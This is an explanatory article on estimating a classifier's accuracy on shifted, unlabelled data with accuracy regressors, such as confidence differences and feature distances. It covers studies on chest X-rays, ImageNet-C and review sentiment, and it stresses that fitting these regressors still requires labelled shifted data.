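# Predicting accuracy on shifted data with regression, and the labelled shifted data it needs

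## What does an accuracy regressor predict, and from what?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share it sorts correctly. Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled examples that come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. The result is a fair guide to accuracy on more data of the same kind. An accuracy regressor is a statistical model that estimates accuracy on unlabelled data of a different kind.

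*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that wants to use a chest X-ray classifier trained on another hospital's images. The hospital needs to know how often the classifier will be right on its own patients. It has plenty of X-rays but no diagnoses for them, and paying radiologists to read several thousand images is slow and expensive.

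Classifiers of this sort often do worse after such a move, but not always. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images and 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health. It scored 0.756 on images from Indiana University, which was not significantly different from its Mount Sinai score. Performance fell significantly in three of their five comparisons.

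The size of the drop is just as hard to guess. In *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection*, an X-ray model trained on one collection and tested on another reached 74.8% accuracy, only 2.7 percentage points below the 77.5% of a model trained and tested within the second collection. In *Accuracy on the Line*, by contrast, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to spot tumours in tissue slides. Models that were about 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on slides from a hospital that was not. The buyer therefore cannot just subtract a standard amount from the vendor's figure. The vendor is also unlikely to have measured the drop, since developers often test such algorithms only on images from the population that supplied the training data, according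 to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*.

### The task and its raw materials

Source data come from the distribution on which the classifier was trained, and target data come from a different one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the task of predicting accuracy in its strictest form. The estimator receives a trained classifier, labelled source data held out from training, and unlabelled target data. It must return one number, the classifier's accuracy on the target data. The classifier stays unchanged because the aim is only to evaluate it. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, call the same problem automatic model evaluation.

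An accuracy regressor predicts a classifier's accuracy on a whole dataset, so an estimate of 80% can be exactly right without identifying which images the classifier got wrong. Some methods instead estimate the gap between source and target accuracy, which is equivalent because source accuracy is known. When the target contains only some of the original classes, Guillory and colleagues measure source accuracy on the shared classes alone, so that the gap doesn't reflect an easier or harder set of classes.

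Without labels, an estimator can still use a neural network's class probabilities and features. For each input, the network returns class probabilities, one number per class, that sum to 1. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, a network that returns 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.1 for no pneumonia predicts pneumonia with a confidence of 0.9. The features are a longer vector of numbers produced by the next-to-last layer. They encode the properties of the image that the final layer uses to choose a class. Researchers can compare two datasets by comparing their features, for instance with the Fréchet distance, which grows as the averages and spreads of the two sets of features differ more.

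A classifier is calibrated on a dataset if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly classifies 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. If the classifier were calibrated on the target data, the hospital could estimate its accuracy by averaging its confidences over the X-rays, with no regressor and no labels.

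This seldom holds exactly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a network's calibration can get worse while its classification error falls. A common fix is temperature scaling, which rescales the network's raw scores by a single factor before they are turned into probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this changes a network's confidence but not its accuracy. But developers choose the factor using held-out data of the same kind as the training data, so it may not suit data from another hospital.

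The pneumonia networks' confidence could be badly calibrated on images from another hospital. Zech and colleagues plotted predicted risk against the observed rate of pneumonia, where a well-calibrated network would give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on images from the National Institutes of Health, to 10.4, for a network trained on the National Institutes of Health images and tested on Mount Sinai's. Much of this miscalibration probably comes from the difference in how common pneumonia was in the two collections. 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health.

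A regressor sidesteps the demand for perfect calibration. It needs only a summary of the unlabelled data that moves together with accuracy in some regular way. The summary might be a distance between features, or the difference of confidences (DoC), which is average confidence on source data minus average confidence on target data. The simplest way to turn a summary into an estimate is linear regression, which fits a straight line:

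estimated accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × summary

The regressor is fitted on datasets whose summary and true accuracy are both known, by choosing the w₀ and w₁ that minimise the squared errors. If the fit gives w₀ = 90 and w₁ = −2, with accuracy in per cent, a new dataset whose summary is 10 gets an estimate of 90 − 2 × 10 = 70%.

The usual score for such estimates is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. If an estimator predicts 70% and 62% for two datasets whose true accuracies are 74% and 60%, it is off by 4 and 2 points, so its MAE is 3 points. Computing the MAE also requires labels, so researchers test estimators on labelled targets and hide the labels from the estimator.

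### Three kinds of change

How well a fitted line carries over depends on what has changed between source and target.

The easiest change to study is programmed corruption, in which a program alters labelled source data, for example by blurring images or adding noise. The standard example is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). They built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) at five strengths each, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. They also supplied one extra type per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and oversaturated or faded colours. Using all 19 types at five strengths, as Garg and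 colleagues do, gives 95 corrupted validation sets.

These sets are useful because they need no new labels. Adding noise to a photograph of a frog doesn't change what it shows, so the original label still applies and anyone can compute a classifier's accuracy on each copy. The copies also vary widely in difficulty, which a regression needs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gets 56.5% of the clean images right. Averaged over the five strengths, its accuracy is 43.5% under changes of brightness and 7.7% under impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper speckle. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark for testing and asked researchers not to train networks on it. Fitting an accuracy regressor to it partly respects that request, because the corrupted images are used to train the regressor but not the classifier. However, a regressor fitted only to blur and noise may have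 learned a rule that doesn't hold for other kinds of shift.

Natural shift comes from how, where or when people collected the data. For ImageNet-V2, researchers gathered new photographs by closely following the original ImageNet procedure, and classifiers still scored differently on them. Other naturally shifted datasets contain video frames, sketches or artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. In the tissue slides that Miller and colleagues used, the hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the samples. No program produced these changes from labelled originals, so someone has to label the new data.

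In a subpopulation shift, the classes stay the same but the subgroups within them change, either in their proportions or because subgroups appear that were absent from training. In an early experiment, Hendrycks and Dietterich took networks already trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer to predict 25 broad types, such as bird, dog and vehicle. They then tested the networks on subtypes that were in the training data and subtypes that were not. The unseen subtypes were noticeably harder to classify, even though a person can recognize an unfamiliar species of bird as a bird. The BREEDS benchmark later turned this idea into a set of standard tests. Subpopulation shift is a problem for anyone who relies on corrupted sets, because filtering photographs of one species does not produce photographs of another.

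A real move can involve several of these changes at once. Patients averaged 63 years old in the Mount Sinai collection and 47 in the National Institutes of Health collection, in addition to any differences in equipment and procedure.

### Two ways to set up the regression

Published work fits regressions to accuracy in two ways, which differ in what counts as a data point.

In the many-datasets design, the researcher holds one classifier fixed and varies the data. Deng and Zheng compare this to ordinary image classification, with a whole dataset in place of each image and the classifier's accuracy on that dataset in place of the class label. They wanted to fit the regressor on many varied datasets that shared the training set's classes, but found very few real ones, so they made their own. They cut the objects out of a labelled seed set from the source distribution and pasted them onto a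 patch of an unrelated photograph. Then they applied three transformations from a set of six that included rotation, translation and colour changes. Each altered set kept the seed set's labels, so they could measure the classifier's accuracy on it and record that alongside a summary of the set's features. They made 3,000 such sets for handwritten digits and 1,600 for natural photographs, and kept the real datasets, two for digits and three for photographs, for the final test.

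Guillory and colleagues follow the same design with ImageNet-C. They fit a separate regressor for each classifier, using 11 types of corruption in their main experiments. The fitted line then estimates the classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled target from the target's summary. To do the same, the hospital would make dozens of degraded copies of the vendor's labelled X-rays and learn how this classifier's accuracy falls as the chosen summary changes.

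In the many-models design, the researcher holds the source and the target fixed and varies the classifier. Miller and colleagues train many models on the same source distribution, with different architectures, settings and amounts of data. They measure each model's accuracy on a labelled source test set and a labelled target test set, and plot the two accuracies as one point per model. A line fitted to these points, after both axes are rescaled, predicts a new model's accuracy on that target from its source accuracy alone. The regression's input is now the model's source accuracy instead of a summary of the target data, and the line applies only to that target. A hospital could use such a line to compare new classifiers, provided that someone had already labelled enough of its X-rays to measure the accuracy of earlier ones.

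| | Many datasets | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The classifier | The source and the target |
| One data point | A shifted dataset | A trained classifier |
| Input column | A summary of the dataset, such as a distance or DoC; no shifted labels needed | Accuracy on source data; source labels needed |
| Outcome column | The classifier's accuracy on that shifted dataset | That classifier's accuracy on the target |
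| Labels needed for the outcome | Those of every fitting set | Those of the target test set |
| Usual origin of those labels | Copied from source data by the corrupting program | Annotation of the target data, or copying if the target is itself a corrupted set |
| Example | Deng and Zheng; Guillory and colleagues | Miller and colleagues |

Each entry in the outcome column is an accuracy, which a researcher can compute only by comparing predictions with true labels. Fitting the regressor therefore requires labels, and "predicting accuracy without labels" describes only how the finished regressor is used. Garg and colleagues count the need for labelled shifted data as a drawback. Even simulating such data well requires knowing in advance how the data will shift, which a developer may not know before deployment.

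In the many-models design, anyone who has the target labels can score the next model on them directly. The line is therefore mostly useful as a practical estimator for people who know the earlier results but cannot access the labels.

### The error from making no estimate

A hospital that skips all this and assumes the vendor's accuracy will carry over is still making an estimate. Guillory and colleagues measured the error of this kind of estimate for twelve ImageNet classifiers on six natural target sets: three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions. Source accuracy differed from true target accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and the averages for individual classifiers ranged from 20 to 26 points. On corrupted images, the average difference was 33 points. The researchers left ImageNet-A out of the natural average because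 its creators chose photographs specifically to fool ImageNet classifiers. The difference on that set was 87 points.

The 23-point figure dates from 2021 and describes classifiers of that time and earlier, the oldest of which, AlexNet, was already nine years old. It also depends on the choice of targets, since it averages over both close imitations of ImageNet and pencil sketches. It is therefore no guide to how much accuracy a current system would lose at a new hospital. It is, however, a suitable baseline for the estimators that Guillory and colleagues tested on the same six sets. A regressor whose MAE on those sets is close to 23 points has gained nothing from its labelled fitting sets.

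## How does a regressor turn the distance between datasets into an accuracy estimate?

Deng and Zheng based their accuracy regressor on an idea from domain adaptation, a field that tries to make a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. Work in that field suggested that accuracy on the new data rises as the features of the two datasets get closer together. If so, a regressor can learn how much accuracy to subtract for each unit of distance between the datasets.

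### Making the fitting sets

Deng and Zheng tried this on handwritten digits and on photographs of twelve classes, such as dogs, boats and buses. For digits, they trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. For photographs, they took ResNet-50, a much larger network already trained on ImageNet, and adapted it to the twelve classes. The source photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined each object.

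The researchers made each fitting set by giving a labelled seed set new backgrounds and applying three of six transformations (rotation, translation, and changes to colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness). The seed images were MNIST's test images and COCO's validation images, neither of which overlap with the training images. The backgrounds in each set came from a patch of one random COCO photograph, and the strength of the transformations varied randomly from image to image. For each set, the researchers recorded the classifier's accuracy and the distance between the set's features and those of the training images.

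They fitted the regressors on 2,000 such sets for digits and 1,000 for photographs, and kept another 1,000 digit sets and 600 photograph sets for validation. Replacing the backgrounds works only if a program can tell which pixels belong to the object. That is easy for MNIST's black-and-white digits, and COCO supplies outlines of the objects in its photographs. A hospital's X-rays would usually come without outlines, so the hospital would have to alter the whole image instead.

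### The Fréchet distance

Deng and Zheng measured how far apart the features lay with the Fréchet distance (FD):

FD = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σₛ + Σₜ − 2(ΣₛΣₜ)^½)

The subscripts s and t refer to the training data and the other dataset, and μₛ and μₜ are their average feature vectors. The first term is the squared length of the difference between the two averages. Σₛ and Σₜ are covariance matrices, tables that record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Tr, the trace, sums the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are identical and grows as the two datasets' features differ more in how widely, or in which directions, they spread.

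For a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μₛ − μₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 5 on the training data with a standard deviation of 2, and 8 on the new data with a standard deviation of 3. The distance is then 3² + 1² = 10.

The distance between two datasets is zero if their features have the same averages and covariances, even if the features are distributed quite differently in other respects. The formula also pools all the classes, so the distance doesn't show whether the features of dogs moved towards those of boats or all the classes moved together.

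A common alternative, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average features of the two datasets, often after transforming the features. Guillory and colleagues skip the transformation and use the length of the difference between μₛ and μₜ, which is 3 in the example above. This length is the square root of the Fréchet distance's first term, and it ignores differences in spread.

### A straight line and a neural network

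Deng and Zheng found a strong negative correlation between distance and accuracy across their synthetic datasets. The Spearman rank correlation was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. This statistic compares the order of the datasets by distance with their order by accuracy, and −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in distance.

The linear regressor predicts accuracy as w₀ + w₁ × FD, where FD, the distance between the datasets, is the only input. w₁ is negative because accuracy falls as the distance grows. The regressor has only two parameters and performed well when fitted on as few as 50 sets.

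The second regressor is a small neural network that receives the distance, the average feature vector μₜ and a compressed version of the covariance matrix Σₜ. A standard ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so its full covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries, far too many to learn from with 1,000 fitting sets. The network therefore replaces each row with a weighted sum of its entries and learns the weights during fitting. This leaves 2,048 numbers, which together with the distance and the 2,048 averages make 4,097 inputs.

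The extra inputs describe where the new features lie as well as how far they have moved. The network can therefore learn that some changes reduce accuracy more than others at the same distance. But it needs more fitting sets than the line does, with more images in each.

### Results on real datasets

Deng and Zheng then applied both regressors to real datasets they had not used for fitting. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and USPS contains scanned digits. PASCAL, Caltech and ImageNet provided photographs of the twelve classes.

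| Real dataset | True accuracy (%) | Linear estimate (%) | Neural estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.46 | 26.28 | 27.52 |
| USPS | 64.08 | 50.14 | 64.11 |
| PASCAL | 86.13 | 83.87 | 87.76 |
| Caltech | 93.40 | 79.77 | 89.39 |
| ImageNet | 88.83 | 83.19 | 91.82 |

They scored the estimates by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight than the MAE does. On digits, the error was 9.87 points for the line and 1.46 for the neural network. On photographs, it was 8.62 and 3.04. The corresponding MAEs, calculated from the table, are 7.4 and 1.0 points for digits and 7.2 and 2.9 for photographs.

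The digit result is impressive. The network predicted both accuracies to within about two points, even though the true values lie almost 40 points apart. But there were only two digit datasets, so the result may be partly luck.

The photograph result is weak evidence that the regressor works. All three true accuracies lie between 86% and 94%, so a constant estimate of 89.45% would have had an error of 3.00, about the same as the network's 3.04. Choosing that constant requires knowing the true accuracies, but its small error shows that three such similar datasets reveal little about a regressor. The network also predicted higher accuracy on ImageNet than on Caltech, although the classifier was more accurate on Caltech. ImageNet is also a doubtful example of unfamiliar data, because ResNet-50 had already trained on it. A rule with no regression, which counts an image as correctly classified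 if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7, had an error of only 1.49 on the photographs, but 18.11 on the digits.

The researchers made more test sets by altering the three photograph collections in ways they hadn't used for fitting, such as shearing the images or masking out part of them. The neural network had a lower error than the line on all nine sets. The line did reasonably well on six, and its three failures were all versions of Caltech. These nine sets add new kinds of alteration but no newly collected images.

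### Distance is not difficulty

Linear regression estimated accuracy on Caltech at 79.77%, but it was actually 93.40%. Caltech's photographs are easy to classify because they show a prominent object against a plain background. The training data came from COCO, whose scenes are cluttered, so the plain backgrounds also put Caltech's features far from those of the training data. The linear regression used only this distance, so its estimate was too low. Deng and Zheng suggest that the neural network did better because some of the fitting sets also had plain backgrounds and high accuracy, from which it would have learned to give distance less weight in such cases. They didn't test this explanation, and the network's estimate was still four points too low.

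This problem can arise on datasets other than Caltech, because the distance measures only how far the features move. A classifier changes its prediction when an image's features cross the boundary between two classes. If a plain background moves every image's features parallel to the boundaries, the distance grows but the predictions stay the same. A much smaller movement straight towards a boundary can make many correct predictions wrong.

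A network's accuracy can differ widely between two datasets that are nearly the same distance from the training data, even when all the shifts are programmed corruptions. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measured a ResNet-50 on corrupted copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two of the copies had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the training data, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. On another pair, with MMD distances of 87.63 and 88.35, its accuracy was 66.53% and 47.73%. A regressor that receives only the distance must give almost the same estimate for both members of each pair, so it must be wrong by about seven points or more on at least one of them.

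These pairs are selected examples and are compatible with a rank correlation of −0.91. If a collection of datasets runs from nearly clean to badly damaged, distance can sort them roughly by accuracy even when datasets at the same distance differ widely in accuracy. A strong correlation across the collection therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a single new dataset. When Guillory and colleagues fitted regressors to corrupted images, the Fréchet distance and MMD both estimated accuracy on natural shifts less well than plain average confidence did.

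Deng and Zheng state that their method assumes the image transformations in the fitting sets can approximate the variation in the real data. If the new dataset contained entirely different classes, the regressor would still return an estimate, but it would be wrong. The same could happen with a dataset made up of ambiguous images or images chosen to fool the classifier. Deng and Zheng propose adding such cases to the fitting sets, or using a separate detector to reject datasets unlike any the regressor was fitted on. But Caltech was far from the training data and still easy to classify, so a detector that rejected datasets for being distant would discard some of those on which the classifier works best.

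Later research has not removed the need for such assumptions. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have studied performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. That paper studies the case where a changed population and faulty data occur together. The way the fitting sets are made also matters. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) compares estimators for programs that locate vehicles and pedestrians in images. One estimator, BoS, was competitive when its fitting sets were made by image augmentation, but often did much worse when they were made by corruption.

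### Fitting on real domains

Fitting sets can also be real rather than synthetic. Before Deng and Zheng's work, Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, fitted regressors on text from real, labelled domains. In their main task, a classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. They used 21 Amazon product categories plus Yelp and IMDB, which gave 23 domains and 506 ordered pairs of a source and a different target. Labelling took little effort because reviewers had already given star ratings, so they counted four or five stars as positive and anything lower as negative. Their other task was part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and it had eight domains and 56 pairs.

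For each pair of source and target domains, they trained a classifier on the source and set the target's labels aside. They measured how much the classifier's accuracy dropped on each of the other labelled domains and fitted a straight line relating that drop to a measure of the domain's distance from the source. They then used the line to predict the drop on the target from its distance.

Their main distance comes from a second classifier, which learns to tell source texts from target texts. If the two domains are alike, it can only guess and is wrong half the time. If they differ clearly, it is seldom wrong. The proxy A-distance turns this into a number:

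proxy A-distance = 1 − 2 × error

The result is 0 when the second classifier guesses at random and 1 when it makes no errors. Guillory and colleagues multiply this by 2, which doesn't affect a regression's predictions because the slope adjusts. They also tried the second classifier's AUC as a distance.

Elsahar and Gallé computed the distance in two ways, from the text itself and from the features of the review classifier's last layer. They expected the features to work better because a classifier should learn to ignore information irrelevant to its task. In a set of newsgroup messages, for example, the "To:" line may immediately show where a message came from but helps little in identifying the names of people and places.

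On reviews, the text version predicted the loss of accuracy with an MAE of 2.51 points and the feature version with an MAE of 2.15. Always predicting the average loss gave an MAE of 5.2. The feature version also reduced the largest reported error from 12.77 points to 4.64. One alternative to these distances, the drop in the classifier's confidence after temperature scaling, had an MAE of 2.67. Another alternative trains a new classifier on the target texts, using the original classifier's predictions as labels, and tests it on the source. It had an MAE of 2.88.

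On part-of-speech tagging, the loss varied so little that always guessing the average was off by only 1.06 points. The feature version reduced this error to 0.89, and the text version did worse than the guess, at 1.24.

The review experiment shows that a distance can be useful when the fitting sets resemble the target. A line fitted to book and film reviews has a fair chance of applying to reviews of something else. The experiment is much broader than a test on three photograph collections, but it doesn't show that real fitting sets work better than synthetic ones, because the two studies differ in their data, classifiers and distances, and Elsahar and Gallé did not fit a regressor to artificially altered reviews for comparison.

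Elsahar and Gallé also reproduced the Caltech problem in text by starting every source review with one tag and every target review with another. The tags have no bearing on whether a review is positive, but they make the two domains trivial to tell apart. The text version of the distance rose to its maximum for every pair, so the regression could not use it to distinguish one target from another. Its MAE was 4.35 points, the same as always guessing the average. The feature version did slightly worse, at 4.60, although it did better when the review classifier had more layers. The drop in confidence was still useful, with an MAE of 2.88 without temperature scaling and 2.81 with it.

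The regressor still needs several labelled domains, and Elsahar and Gallé acknowledge that labelling them is a real burden and may be unrealistic in many settings. In their experiments the error fell as they added domains, but they judged it acceptable with only three. *Predicting Temporal Performance Drop of Deployed Production Spoken Language Understanding Models* applies a similar idea to systems that interpret speech. Its estimator also needs labels, but only during training.

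### Newer distance-based estimators

Later researchers have tried to make the summary depend on class boundaries as well as on overall movement. Xie and colleagues dropped the comparison with the training data. They group the target images by the class that the network predicts and measure how far apart the groups lie:

dispersion score = log( Σⱼ mⱼ‖μ̄ − μⱼ‖² / (k − 1) )

Here k is the number of classes, mⱼ is the number of images in group j, μⱼ is the average feature vector of that group and μ̄ is the average over all images. Well-separated groups give a high score, which should go with high accuracy. On the corrupted copies of CIFAR-10, a straight line fitted to this score accounted for about 97% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.972).

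The fit behind that figure used corrupted images and did not test natural shifts. The groups are also based on the network's predictions rather than the true classes, so a network that classified nearly all the boats as buses could still produce well-separated groups, and the score would be too high.

Other work compares datasets class by class. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. In a test with a simple classifier for MNIST digits, its new distance had a weak correlation with accuracy, about −0.45, compared with an also weak −0.35 for an earlier distance of the same type. A class-by-class comparison also requires the class of each example, which is unknown for an unlabelled target.

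*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) measures the Wasserstein distance between the labels a radar detector assigns and the true labels. Unlike a distance between features, this is tied directly to mistakes, because it sets a lower limit on the error rate. If a detector reports a target in 30% of cases but only 20% contain one, at least 10% of its answers must be wrong. But calculating the distance requires the true proportions, so it is better suited to explaining why an estimate failed than to making one.

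*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaEvaluator, the most developed recent version of Deng and Zheng's design. MetaEvaluator replaces the single distance with three: the Fréchet distance, a Mahalanobis distance that gives more weight to rare examples, and a Wasserstein distance that compares the features along many separate directions. A small neural network learns how combinations of the three relate to accuracy, so in principle it can give different estimates for two datasets with the same Fréchet distance.

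MetaEvaluator also uses one regressor for many classifiers. Deng and Zheng's method needs a new regressor for each classifier, because the features and their relation to accuracy depend on the classifier. Pham and colleagues instead describe each classifier with a short list of numbers and keep the rest of the regressor fixed. For a new classifier, they adjust only that list, which takes one to two minutes in total.

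To make the fitting sets, the researchers used an image generator to edit the lighting, materials, camera position, background or weather in labelled photographs. Such edits are closer to natural variation than added noise is, but they can also change what a photograph shows, making the old label wrong. The researchers therefore filtered out failed edits with a second model, which scores how well an image matches a description. They produced about 2.5 million images at an estimated cost of $457, and drew fitting sets of 10,000 examples from their data.

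On five image classifiers held out of the fitting, MetaEvaluator had an MAE of 3.76 points, compared with 11.80 for Deng and Zheng's method. Using the same three distances to find the most similar labelled datasets, then averaging the classifier's accuracy on them, gave 9.74. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how distance relates to accuracy rather than from finding a close match. The design also works for language models that turn questions into database queries. For models that reveal only their text output, such as GPT-5.1, the researchers took the features from a separate text encoder, and the MAE averaged 4.71 points over five models.

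Pham and colleagues call the method label-free, but like other accuracy regressors it needs labelled shifted data for fitting, and it needs such data again to adjust to each new classifier. They leave reducing this dependence to future work. The fitting sets must also cover the relevant kinds of change. When they cut the coverage of their synthetic data to half or less, the MAE rose from 3.06 to 5.23 points, and at a quarter or less it reached 6.84.

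## How does a regressor use the model's own outputs?

Plain average confidence requires no fitting, yet it predicted accuracy on natural shifts better than the Fréchet distance and MMD in tests by Guillory and colleagues. This is probably because confidence, unlike a distance, changes little when the features move parallel to the boundaries between classes.

### From average confidence to a difference

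Average confidence (AC) is the mean of the highest class probability over a dataset:

AC = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of inputs and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class j for input i. AC is on the same scale as accuracy, so it can serve directly as an estimate of accuracy.

That estimate is too high when the classifier is overconfident, meaning that it is right less often than its confidence suggests. If b stands for the average overconfidence on a dataset, then

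AC = accuracy + b

and AC overestimates accuracy by exactly b. Guillory and colleagues illustrate this with a ResNet-101, whose average confidence exceeded its accuracy both on ImageNet's validation images and on a set of sketches.

They therefore propose the difference of confidences (DoC). With S for source and T for target, it is

DoC = AC_S − AC_T

Writing each AC as accuracy plus overconfidence gives

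DoC = (accuracy_S − accuracy_T) + (b_S − b_T)

If the classifier is equally overconfident on both datasets, the second bracket is zero and DoC equals the drop in accuracy, however large the overconfidence is. Subtracting DoC from the known source accuracy then gives the target accuracy. Source accuracy and both averages cover only the classes that source and target share, so confidence is the highest probability among those classes.

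### What the fitted line adds

Here is an invented example. A vendor's X-ray classifier is 80% accurate on source data, with an average confidence of 84%. On a hospital's unlabelled X-rays, its average confidence is 70%, so DoC is 84 − 70 = 14 points. Suppose also that someone has fitted a line to labelled shifted data and found that the drop in accuracy is 1 + 1.3 × DoC, which comes to 19.2 points. The hospital could then make three different estimates:

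| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy | Overconfidence that this implies on the hospital's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 70 | 70% | 0 points |
| DoC used directly | 80 − 14 | 66% | 4 points |
| DoC with the fitted line | 80 − 19.2 | 60.8% | 9.2 points |

The classifier was overconfident by 4 points on source data. AC does not correct for this, and direct DoC subtracts the same 4 points on shifted data. The fitted line can correct for overconfidence that grows as the data get harder.

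The slope of 1.3 means that accuracy falls by 1.3 points for each point of lost confidence. This classifier's confidence therefore falls too little, by only about 0.77 points for each point of lost accuracy. The intercept of 1 point is the predicted drop in accuracy when average confidence doesn't change. It should arguably be zero, since both DoC and the drop are zero on the source data, but the best straight line through a set of shifted datasets need not pass through that point, especially if the true relation is curved.

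Source data alone cannot determine the slope, because they provide only the point where DoC and the drop in accuracy are both zero, and a line of any slope can pass through that point. The hospital's X-rays provide a DoC of 14 but no known drop in accuracy. To learn the slope, a researcher needs labelled shifted datasets, on which confidence has changed and accuracy is known. Using DoC directly assumes a slope of 1. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, fitting a line to corrupted images instead cut the average error on natural shifts from about 7 points to 5.

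The subtraction matters less once a line is fitted. For one classifier and a fixed set of classes, source confidence is constant, so lines fitted to AC and DoC make exactly the same predictions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical R² values for AC and DoC, differing by no more than 0.001 for each of five classifiers on ImageNet-C. The subtraction is useful when there is no fitted line, when the set of classes changes, or when someone compares several classifiers.

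Papers use the name DoC for both versions. Kivimäki (2025) describes it as a regressor trained on the difference, while Deng and colleagues use the difference directly. Only the regressor needs labelled shifted data, so it helps to check which version a paper used when comparing published DoC results.

### Entropy in place of confidence

Confidence uses only the highest probability. Entropy uses all of them:

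H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Entropy is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For example, a classifier might return 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for one image and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. Its confidence is 0.6 on both, but the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.67 on the first and 0.95 on the second.

Guillory and colleagues define the difference of average entropy (DoE) in the same way as DoC:

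DoE = average H on source data − average H on target data

DoE is usually negative on harder data, because entropy rises as the classifier becomes less certain. It isn't in units of accuracy, so it can't be meaningfully subtracted from source accuracy and always needs a regression. After fitting, it was less accurate than DoC on natural shifts. When Guillory and colleagues replaced the straight line with a small neural network, DoE matched DoC on corrupted images but not on natural shifts. The extra probabilities DoE uses therefore added little, and they attribute DoC's advantage to ignoring those probabilities.

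### When overconfidence doesn't cancel

Overconfidence can be expected to differ between source and target, and direct DoC fails when it does. According to Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, a classifier's probabilities can reflect uncertainty from overlapping classes but are much worse at reflecting uncertainty from unfamiliar types of input. For example, a classifier may be suitably unsure about a borderline case of pneumonia from a familiar scanner, yet very sure, and wrong, about an image from an unfamiliar one. Accuracy then falls further than confidence, so DoC is too small and the accuracy estimate is too high.

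A fitted slope corrects for overconfidence only if the overconfidence grows on the target as it did on the fitting sets. On natural shifts, Guillory and colleagues' confidence-based estimates tended to be too high, even those from regressors fitted to corrupted images. The fitted version of DoC did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers. Its estimates there were off by 39 points on average, compared with 48 for AC.

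The way developers train a classifier can also make the slope misleading. DoC's advantage over AC shrank sharply for classifiers trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of images to make a classifier more robust to corruption. For the classifier trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, DoC did worse than AC. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the regression on synthetic corruptions may make its predictions worse when training has already prepared the classifier for such corruptions. A hospital would have to ask the vendor how it trained the classifier, because good performance on blurred and noisy copies of the source images may not carry over to images from another hospital's equipment.

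The slope can be wrong even when the target is also a programmed corruption. Guillory and colleagues fitted their lines to noise, weather and digital effects, then tested them on eight other corruptions. DoC gave better estimates than AC for six of them but worse estimates for defocus blur and Gaussian blur, and the researchers don't know why.

### Regressors that use the whole distribution of outputs

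Averaging a model's outputs discards most of the information in them. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.75 on every record in one dataset, while in another it is 0.5 on half the records and 1 on the rest. AC is 75% for both, but the second pattern might come from a fault that affected half the records. A regressor can distinguish the two datasets if it receives percentiles of the outputs, such as the values below which 10%, 50% and 90% of them fall.

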